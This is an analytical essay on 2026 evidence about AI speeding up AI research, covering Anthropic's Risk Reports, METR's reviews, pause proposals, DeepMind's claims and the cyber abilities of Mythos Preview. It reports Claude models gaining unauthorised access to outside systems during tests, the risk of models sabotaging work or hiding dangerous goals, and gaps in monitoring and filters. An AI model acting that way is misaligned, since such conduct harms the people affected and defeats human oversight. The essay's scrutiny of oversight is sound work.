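Favaro and Clark included the second set to check whether the judge simply favours answers written by AI, and the 20 percent result is fairly reassuring. They use the 129 moments mainly to compare models over time, which is a better use of them, but even then the evidence is modest. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the rise from 51 to 64 percent is probably real but its size is uncertain. They don't say whether newer models also did better at the 127 good moments. That would be more useful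 to know, because an AI system running its own research would have to recognise good directions as well as avoid bad ones.

### From eight times the code to faster research

The internal measures don't directly answer the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement, which is how much faster the research itself is going. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to work this out from the eightfold increase in code. He used a production function, a formula economists use to describe how different inputs combine to produce an output. The simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, looks like this:

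research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. The other work includes thinking, planning experiments and communicating. Kwa assumed that β was 0.5 and that AI had not sped up the other work. Producing 8 times as much code would then multiply research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83, the same as making every researcher 2.83 times faster at everything.

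More code may not help much if researchers are short of time to think, so Kwa tried a more general formula in which code and other work can range from poor substitutes for each other to very good ones. Over a wide range of assumptions, his estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers will move their time away from coding, and they could merge eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. At an eightfold increase, these effects happen to cancel almost exactly. Kwa's estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

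The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps at 0.5 throughout, though he says he is quite uncertain about it. In his simple formula, the uplift would be exactly 2 if researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, and about 1.7 if they spent a quarter. Anthropic presumably has a better idea of the real share than Kwa does.

His calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which he gives several reasons to doubt. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task, though this estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for that would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Researchers may also produce low-value code because it takes almost no effort or because they enjoy working with the agents.

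Some of the additional code is clearly valuable. Favaro and Clark describe more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the time saved is not a good measure of the work's value.

Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5. He said that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. His colleague Nate Rush found a doubling plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single number. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. I find Rush's objection persuasive because,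 although the formula is robust to the things Kwa varied most carefully, the main uncertainty is in the number he started with.

Even an uplift of 2.5 would not mean that Anthropic's AI was improving 2.5 times faster, because progress also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling. Kwa shows that this is compatible with his estimate, using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher. Under this rule, the speed of progress depends on researcher speed to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. If researchers are 2.83 times faster and computing power stays the same, progress is only 1.77 times faster. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of progress.

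By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had published three different numbers about roughly the same period. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, its research staff thought they produced four times as much, and AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall progress. All three could be accurate. The last is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, yet Favaro and Clark omit it and put the eightfold figure near the top. They are honest about the weaknesses of the numbers they chose, but including the lower one would have given readers a better sense of the scale.

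### Three futures and a conditional pause

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, progress levels off, perhaps because more computing power and data do not produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. They expect large changes even then, as businesses and governments learn to use existing AI. But they think this future is unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve.

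Favaro and Clark consider it likely that AI will do most of the work of AI development while humans still choose the directions and judge the results. In that case, companies would become far more productive, and the same tools could help governments watch whole populations. In the remaining scenario, AI systems also choose the directions and build their own successors. The pace would then depend on computing power, and people would mostly try to check what the systems were doing. Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about how this would affect safety. AI systems might work out how to keep their successors under control, or small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control.

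The main question is whether AI will acquire research judgement as it has acquired other skills. Favaro and Clark point out that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and later became good at it. They also argue that judgement may not matter much, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a reasonable reason to expect further acceleration, but much weaker support for the idea that AI could do without human direction altogether. Their observation that progress has not yet slowed on any measure covers only skills that someone has found a way to measure, and judgement is among the hardest to measure.

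Some of the paper's numbers also seem inconsistent. "When AI builds itself" cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. It puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 percent and stays at human speed, the whole job can go at most 20 times faster. But in the future the paper describes as likely, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Even a hundredfold gain would require the part that stays slow to be no more than 1 percent of the original work.

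At the end of the paper, Favaro and Clark support having the option to slow down or pause AI development. They write that Anthropic expects to do so if other developers at or near the frontier do the same and everyone can verify it. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The press often oversimplified this proposal. According to the headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Anthropic had urged "a global pause".

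The main difficulty with a joint pause is verifying that every company has stopped. Favaro and Clark compare this with arms control and note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The computers involved have many other uses, and any company that secretly continued could take the lead. Favaro and Clark think a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, because it would mostly change which company was ahead.

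Anthropic's promise to stop only if every serious rival stops too is, on its own, weak evidence of its sincerity, because it requires no sacrifice until they do. Nolan noted that the paper appeared a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. Anthropic had also weakened its own commitments in February, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company's position is at least consistent, and the condition about rivals is sensible.

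The company's actions to make a pause possible are better evidence. In June, Favaro and Clark promised to research verification and to hold discussions with governments, other companies and outside groups. Four days later, OpenAI's leaders moved in a similar direction when Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also said that by March 2028 AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside the company's own researchers.

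In September Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), an article posted by a user on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators monitor its training and safety work with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI said it would support similar reviews. METR had already started working inside Anthropic in August. This is a practical step towards verification, because inspectors would need that kind of access to confirm that a company had stopped. It's a long way from the system the paper described, which would have to cover competitors in several countries.

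On 30 November Amodei made a narrower proposal. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that he asked the US Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models. During that time a company could not use the new model to help develop the next one. This proposal is more convincing than the one in June because it would not depend on rivals volunteering and would also slow Anthropic, which says its own models are speeding up its work. But it would do little about developers outside the United States, and inspectors would have to find out how a company was using a model internally.

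### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's published assessment of its own progress was much less alarming. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. FutureSearch notes that the company's documentation for the model also lists both of its warning thresholds in this area as not reached, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it.

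DeepMind reached this conclusion even though AI was producing 91.3 percent of the company's code changes by September, according to 虎嗅网. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared codebase, counted as fully autonomous, meaning the AI finished the job with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

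Weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu credited the approach with better models and a faster schedule but did not claim that the process ran by itself.

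Part of the conflict is over wording, because Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design, train and debug the next model, not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. The situation may also have changed after September, since three of the four models came out after Argon. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents now control some of the computing power that DeepMind uses to develop future versions of Gemini.

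AI could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Both the October finding and Kavukcuoglu would then be right. This explanation fits less well with his claim that AI also made the launch schedule faster, although a company can release models more often without improving them any faster.

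The incentives were different too. A safety report that found a large acceleration could bring the company closer to its own thresholds and lead to extra safeguards. An interview with the *Financial Times* reaches investors, and Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's enormous spending. Both documents come from people with a stake in the matter, but I would give more weight to the report because it sets out definitions and findings that others can challenge.

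### Whether the companies measure the same thing

Most of the figures can't be compared directly, because those that look most alike use different units and the most important ones are too vague.

| Question | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| How much code does AI write? | More than 80 percent of merged code, counted in lines (May 2026) | 91.3 percent of code changes (September 2026) |
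| How often does AI work without much help? | 76 percent of its most open-ended sessions succeeded without correction, as judged by Claude (May 2026) | 11.9 percent of merge requests took fewer than three rounds of instruction (September 2026) |
| Has AI sped up overall progress? | By "well short of" a doubling (April 2026) | No significant acceleration (October 2026) |

The first row doesn't show which company relies more on AI, because a code change can be one line or a thousand. The large gap in the second row may not reflect a large difference in how independent the two companies' agents are. An engineer could give Claude ten instructions in a session without correcting a mistake. Anthropic could count that as a success, while under DeepMind's definition the work would not be autonomous.

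Anthropic's "well short of" a doubling and DeepMind's "no significant acceleration" could describe the same change in the overall pace of progress. A 20 percent increase would fit Anthropic's wording, and DeepMind might not consider it significant. When Kwa wrote his note in July, Anthropic had not published the method behind its estimate.

The comparison would be easier if an outside evaluator measured every developer the same way. METR did some of this in its November assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, but that the figure fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison, even when the same people do the measuring.

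Better numbers may not settle the argument about where this leads. Toner, Beers and colleagues found in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The figure of more than 80 percent of merged code is consistent with either view. A rise in the 20 percent figure from the next-step test would be harder for the second group to explain, and Anthropic could report that figure with every new model.

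## Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's review

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both the models it sells and those that only its staff use. Anthropic gives a specific conclusion about each risk, which an outside reviewer can agree or disagree with. METR has reviewed parts of several reports after reading material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

Anthropic's risk reports began as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the company's summer 2025 models and put the risk of sabotage at very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR had read unredacted drafts. Anthropic introduced the duties in February 2026 with version 3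 of the policy, and now expects to publish a report every three to six months.

### What the rewritten policy commits Anthropic to

The policy used to work mainly through if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of danger, Anthropic would have certain safeguards ready or would not go ahead. Version 3 dropped that promise. It distinguishes the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, which the company sets out as goals in a separate "roadmap". Many of the company's remaining obligations are procedural. It has to write the reports, give its reasons and put the decision before named executives.

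The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the new approach because it weighs costs against benefits, which a strict if-then rule does not allow. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier allows it to do useful things.

Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised Anthropic in October for giving up its promise to slow down or stop. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost it money, such as delaying its Mythos model. Amodei has a point, since a rule from 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But a commitment is weak if the company can loosen it whenever it becomes hard to keep.

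In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with a model that is obviously risky even if it hasn't technically crossed one. If he is right, outsiders should pay less attention to how the thresholds are worded and more to how well Anthropic argues its case in each report.

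### From numbered claims to a verdict

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by a model and of the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic gave these ratings in words rather than probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

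Anthropic bases the section on sabotage on four numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its usual training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Claim 2 is that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no such goals, and Claim 3 is that the model would be very unlikely to succeed in hiding them. Claim 4 is that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make it hard for the model to do much damage under Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic accepts that none of the first three is enough alone. It combines all four with an account of its safeguards, then goes through eight ways sabotage could happen.

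Anthropic gives three reasons for Claim 1:

- People had used its earlier models widely, including for important work, without the warning signs that Anthropic would expect from a model with dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor.
- The training tasks did not seem to reward seeking power. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score each training environment from 0 to 100 for this danger, and no environment it managed to grade scored above 18.
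- When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were usually inconsistent or easy to expose, so a small accident in training seemed unlikely to produce a skilled schemer.

These reasons are sensible, but none of them measures the risk directly. A score of 18 out of 100 has no agreed meaning, and it came from a model closely related to the one being assessed. The first reason also holds only if Anthropic would have noticed any earlier trouble. The company admits that it can't use the same reasoning for every future model, because the reasoning works only while each new model is similar to one that people have already used for some time.

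### METR's review of the section on automated research

Anthropic is concerned that automating research with AI could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or let AI systems escape human control. In February it judged this risk "very low", a judgment that depended on showing that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research.

The company's tests could no longer show this convincingly. The model came close to the maximum score on most of one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out a match with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a better-than-even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in the published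 report that none of them believed this.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came out in May. METR had seen a non-public supplement with the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some data on whether AI research was speeding up. It also had material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. However, METR had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff.

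METR considered the small sample a minor issue and was more concerned that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result, even though a 40 percent risk is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting staff write in any number.

The wording may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Anthropic named the safety level it was considering in the survey's title, and told staff in the first line that their answers would be a main input on whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this minor too, but recommended more neutral language.

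After its 2025 trial with developers, METR had a more serious doubt about whether people can answer such questions well at all. It was especially sceptical of guesses about how much a model could improve with better tools when staff had not used it for long. Anthropic's published results partly support this doubt. The 16 people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent. Different jobs could explain part of that range, but probably not all.

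Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But it noted that following up on only the worrying answers can bias a result, since people may find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in conversation than on a form.

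One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR said an accurate summary would be fifteen people below 50 percent, after follow-up, and one who didn't directly answer. One answer doesn't change the overall result much, but the mistake made the model look safer, and readers of the published report could not have found it.

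METR also thought that even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, and AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction. A month later, "When AI builds itself", from Anthropic's own Institute, described a similar future as likely. METR added that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would become dangerous before automated research in other fields did, though METR considered this probably correct.

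Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

This makes the review less reassuring than its conclusion suggests. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February without some of the evidence that later persuaded METR, because nobody yet had months of experience with the model. The review also came too late to inform the next decision, since by May Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

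### The second version of the review

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and two complete reviews on 27 April. In the original review, METR judges the report as it stood that day, and in the updated review it assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR had used the same method in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

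The differences between the April reviews are small. In the updated one, METR dropped its complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to disclose the answer. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had made the survey results sound slightly stronger by leaving out the word "modest" when describing them. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it kept its main criticisms of the survey and the overall argument, and still found the evidence inadequate.

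METR recommends that readers use the original. This is good advice, because someone who read only the updated review's summary could easily think that Anthropic had presented its evidence properly from the start. Still, publishing both versions lets a company correct a mistake without removing it from the record.

Anthropic could fix the missing answer by editing a sentence, but fixing the survey's design would require a better survey. The company later surveyed a much larger group, 130 research staff, but asked about productivity rather than whether a model could replace someone.

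### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change Anthropic attributed to recent security incidents involving its models. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's claims still supported "very low", but that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That was a reasonable decision, and it somewhat embarrassed the company.

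The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight main claims about misalignment and a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised one of his own concerns, that tests become less informative when developers know in advance what they will measure. However, Claude can hardly count as an independent reviewer of its own safety.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research to a doubling in the pace of progress from its rate before AI began to speed it up. This addresses much of METR's earlier objection, because the pace could double long before AI replaced every researcher. Anthropic said it had not reached the new threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

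The evidence on Anthropic's most capable internal model, Model 2, was mixed. Mowshowitz reports that it was only about a month's normal progress ahead on a general index of capability. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The spread in METR's separate estimates of Anthropic's speed-up suggests that a doubling is hard to establish. This kind of threshold is better than one that only full automation would trigger, but Anthropic still has a lot of discretion over how to measure it.

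For novel biological and chemical weapons, the threshold now focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will miss other ways a model could help.

Anthropic also revised its rules for the reports, setting a coverage date about a month before publication and changing the scope of redactions, how it accounts for them, and how the reports are governed and reviewed. When the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review. Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time. METR did its reviews because Anthropic asked for them, which is a weaker safeguard than having trustees insist on a review.

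### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported what may have been the most serious admission in the August report: filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many of the checks were not good enough.

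Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62 others. Nobody can be sure how many dangerous conversations the search missed.

The gap also affects how much weight the February report deserves. Anthropic had listed these filters among the main protections for its stronger models, and had rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, at a time when the filters were off for tens of thousands of people. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article from a Japanese news site, describes a review of the February assessment by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. SecureBio received the unredacted report, 110 pages of additional material and answers to more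 than 70 questions, and in July it agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Whether or not SecureBio knew about the gap, even a well-informed reviewer depends on the company to find and report its own faults.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem themselves, and admitting it could only embarrass Anthropic. Both facts make its account more credible and are some evidence that the company is willing to publish bad news. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind partly because Anthropic disclosed so much that it didn't have to. For instance, it also admitted that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. His improved opinion depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check from what Anthropic did disclose.

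A company can also be honest about a fault without knowing its full extent. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked, among other things, whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only incidents.

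Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Outside review was useful here before METR had drawn any conclusions, because preparing for it led the company to search again.

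The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A month later, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because it had seen no serious warning signs in earlier models. The incident doesn't prove that the model had such goals, because Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. But the company didn't notice the incident for about seven months, so the absence of known warning signs is weaker evidence than it seemed in February.

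### METR's objections in October

On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low but disagreed about why. According to 春夏冬, they thought the main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not Anthropic's safeguards or training.

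This disagreement matters more for future models than for the July ones. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. It criticised one of the main tests as a poor measure of the ability Anthropic wanted to assess. Some later incidents were of a kind that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which made METR doubt that whole part of the argument.

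The internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After reading them, METR rated two of the possible routes to sabotage as riskier than the public evidence suggested, and thought less of the company's monitoring. It recommended that Anthropic release four of the redacted items. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, but together they gave the public a somewhat more favourable picture, which comes close to selective publication.

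Anthropic commented on the review before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved their experimental method, but changed none of their conclusions. 春夏冬 published a detailed account of the review three days after it came out and mentioned no further reply from the company.

### METR's own independence

METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026), so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. But METR also asks the public for donations, which can create a different problem, because people who have become rich from AI companies may also be the most likely to fund research on AI risk. Judging a reviewer's independence therefore involves checking who its large donors are as well as whether the company pays it.

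METR depends on Anthropic more heavily for access. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR's work elsewhere also depends on companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part. Because any company can turn METR away, it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access, so there is no sign so far that METR has lost access because of its criticism.

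The terms on which METR could publish varied during 2026:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February section on automated research (May) | Non-public supplement, survey questions and written answers | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Company data, an interview and limited testing | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
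| Review of the August section on misalignment (October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows that harsh conclusions might not be published. However, during the review of the February report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had then blocked its publication.

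On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, with exceptions including customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of the models. Anthropic can't stop this team from publishing its analysis, but it can require the removal of information in categories agreed in advance. Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into those categories, though METR may tell the public what access it received.

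Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. In the long run, it would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay for this work, but neither source of funding exists yet. For now, it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar evaluations, and it has discussed having nonprofits such as METR cover part of the cost of embedded work. METR's arrangement is better for independence, but a nonprofit may struggle to pay for a permanent team inside every frontier developer.

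In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely but could not publish all of its reasons for them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors could use evidence about what speeds up AI research. But the same explanation could also be used to hide an embarrassing result, and METR is one of the few outsiders who could tell whether that had happened.

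## Security warnings whose evidence is partly withheld

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into several plausible paragraphs, and published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

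By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its outside partners had found that readers often considered the model's text credible, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two researchers from Brown University had also released their own copy of the full model in August, without any obvious harm. This suggests OpenAI's fears about this model were exaggerated, although the company had described the staged release as partly an experiment in how to publish such systems.

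Once the full model was public, anyone could test OpenAI's claims about it. Warnings about hacking and weapons are harder to check, because publishing all the evidence can also show people how to cause the harm.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers handle this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maintainers privately. The maintainers get a fixed period to repair the flaw, and the finder publishes the details after the repair or when the period ends. Without a deadline, maintainers could leave the flaw in place and keep it secret indefinitely.

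Anthropic follows a version of this procedure. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that contractors check the most serious reports before the company sends them out, so that maintainers aren't overwhelmed by false alarms. Anthropic promised to publish the documents behind certain claims within 135 days of telling the affected party.

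The public therefore gets the warning months before most of the proof. The procedure works best when someone is responsible for the flawed product and can fix it, as is usually the case with a software bug. No single organization can fix a weakness in a mathematical method that the whole internet uses, and there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from a biological weapon.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

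On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The Frontier Red Team, by then part of the Anthropic Institute, published the technical case the same day. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of it.

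For its most striking evidence, the team asked models to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already repaired. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so these successes don't amount to 181 ways into an ordinary person's computer. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

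As evidence of the model's ability to find flaws, the team described a few examples in detail. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These examples are strong evidence because the maintainers had repaired the flaws and outsiders could inspect the old and new code. But more than 99 percent of the flaws the team had found were still unrepaired, so readers had to judge thousands of flaws by the few that Anthropic had picked.

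Carlini and colleagues tried to estimate the severity of the remaining findings from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. If that rate held for the rest, the team calculated, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. However, Anthropic's procedure sends the highest-rated reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. The contractors also worked for Anthropic.

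### The restricted release

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

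Holding back the model cost Anthropic some sales, which makes the warning more credible. But it was also good marketing, because the programme introduced the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

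### What outside tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

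The Institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This improvement is clear but much smaller than the jump from 2 exploits to 181, probably because a long attack needs many skills and Opus 4.6 already had several.

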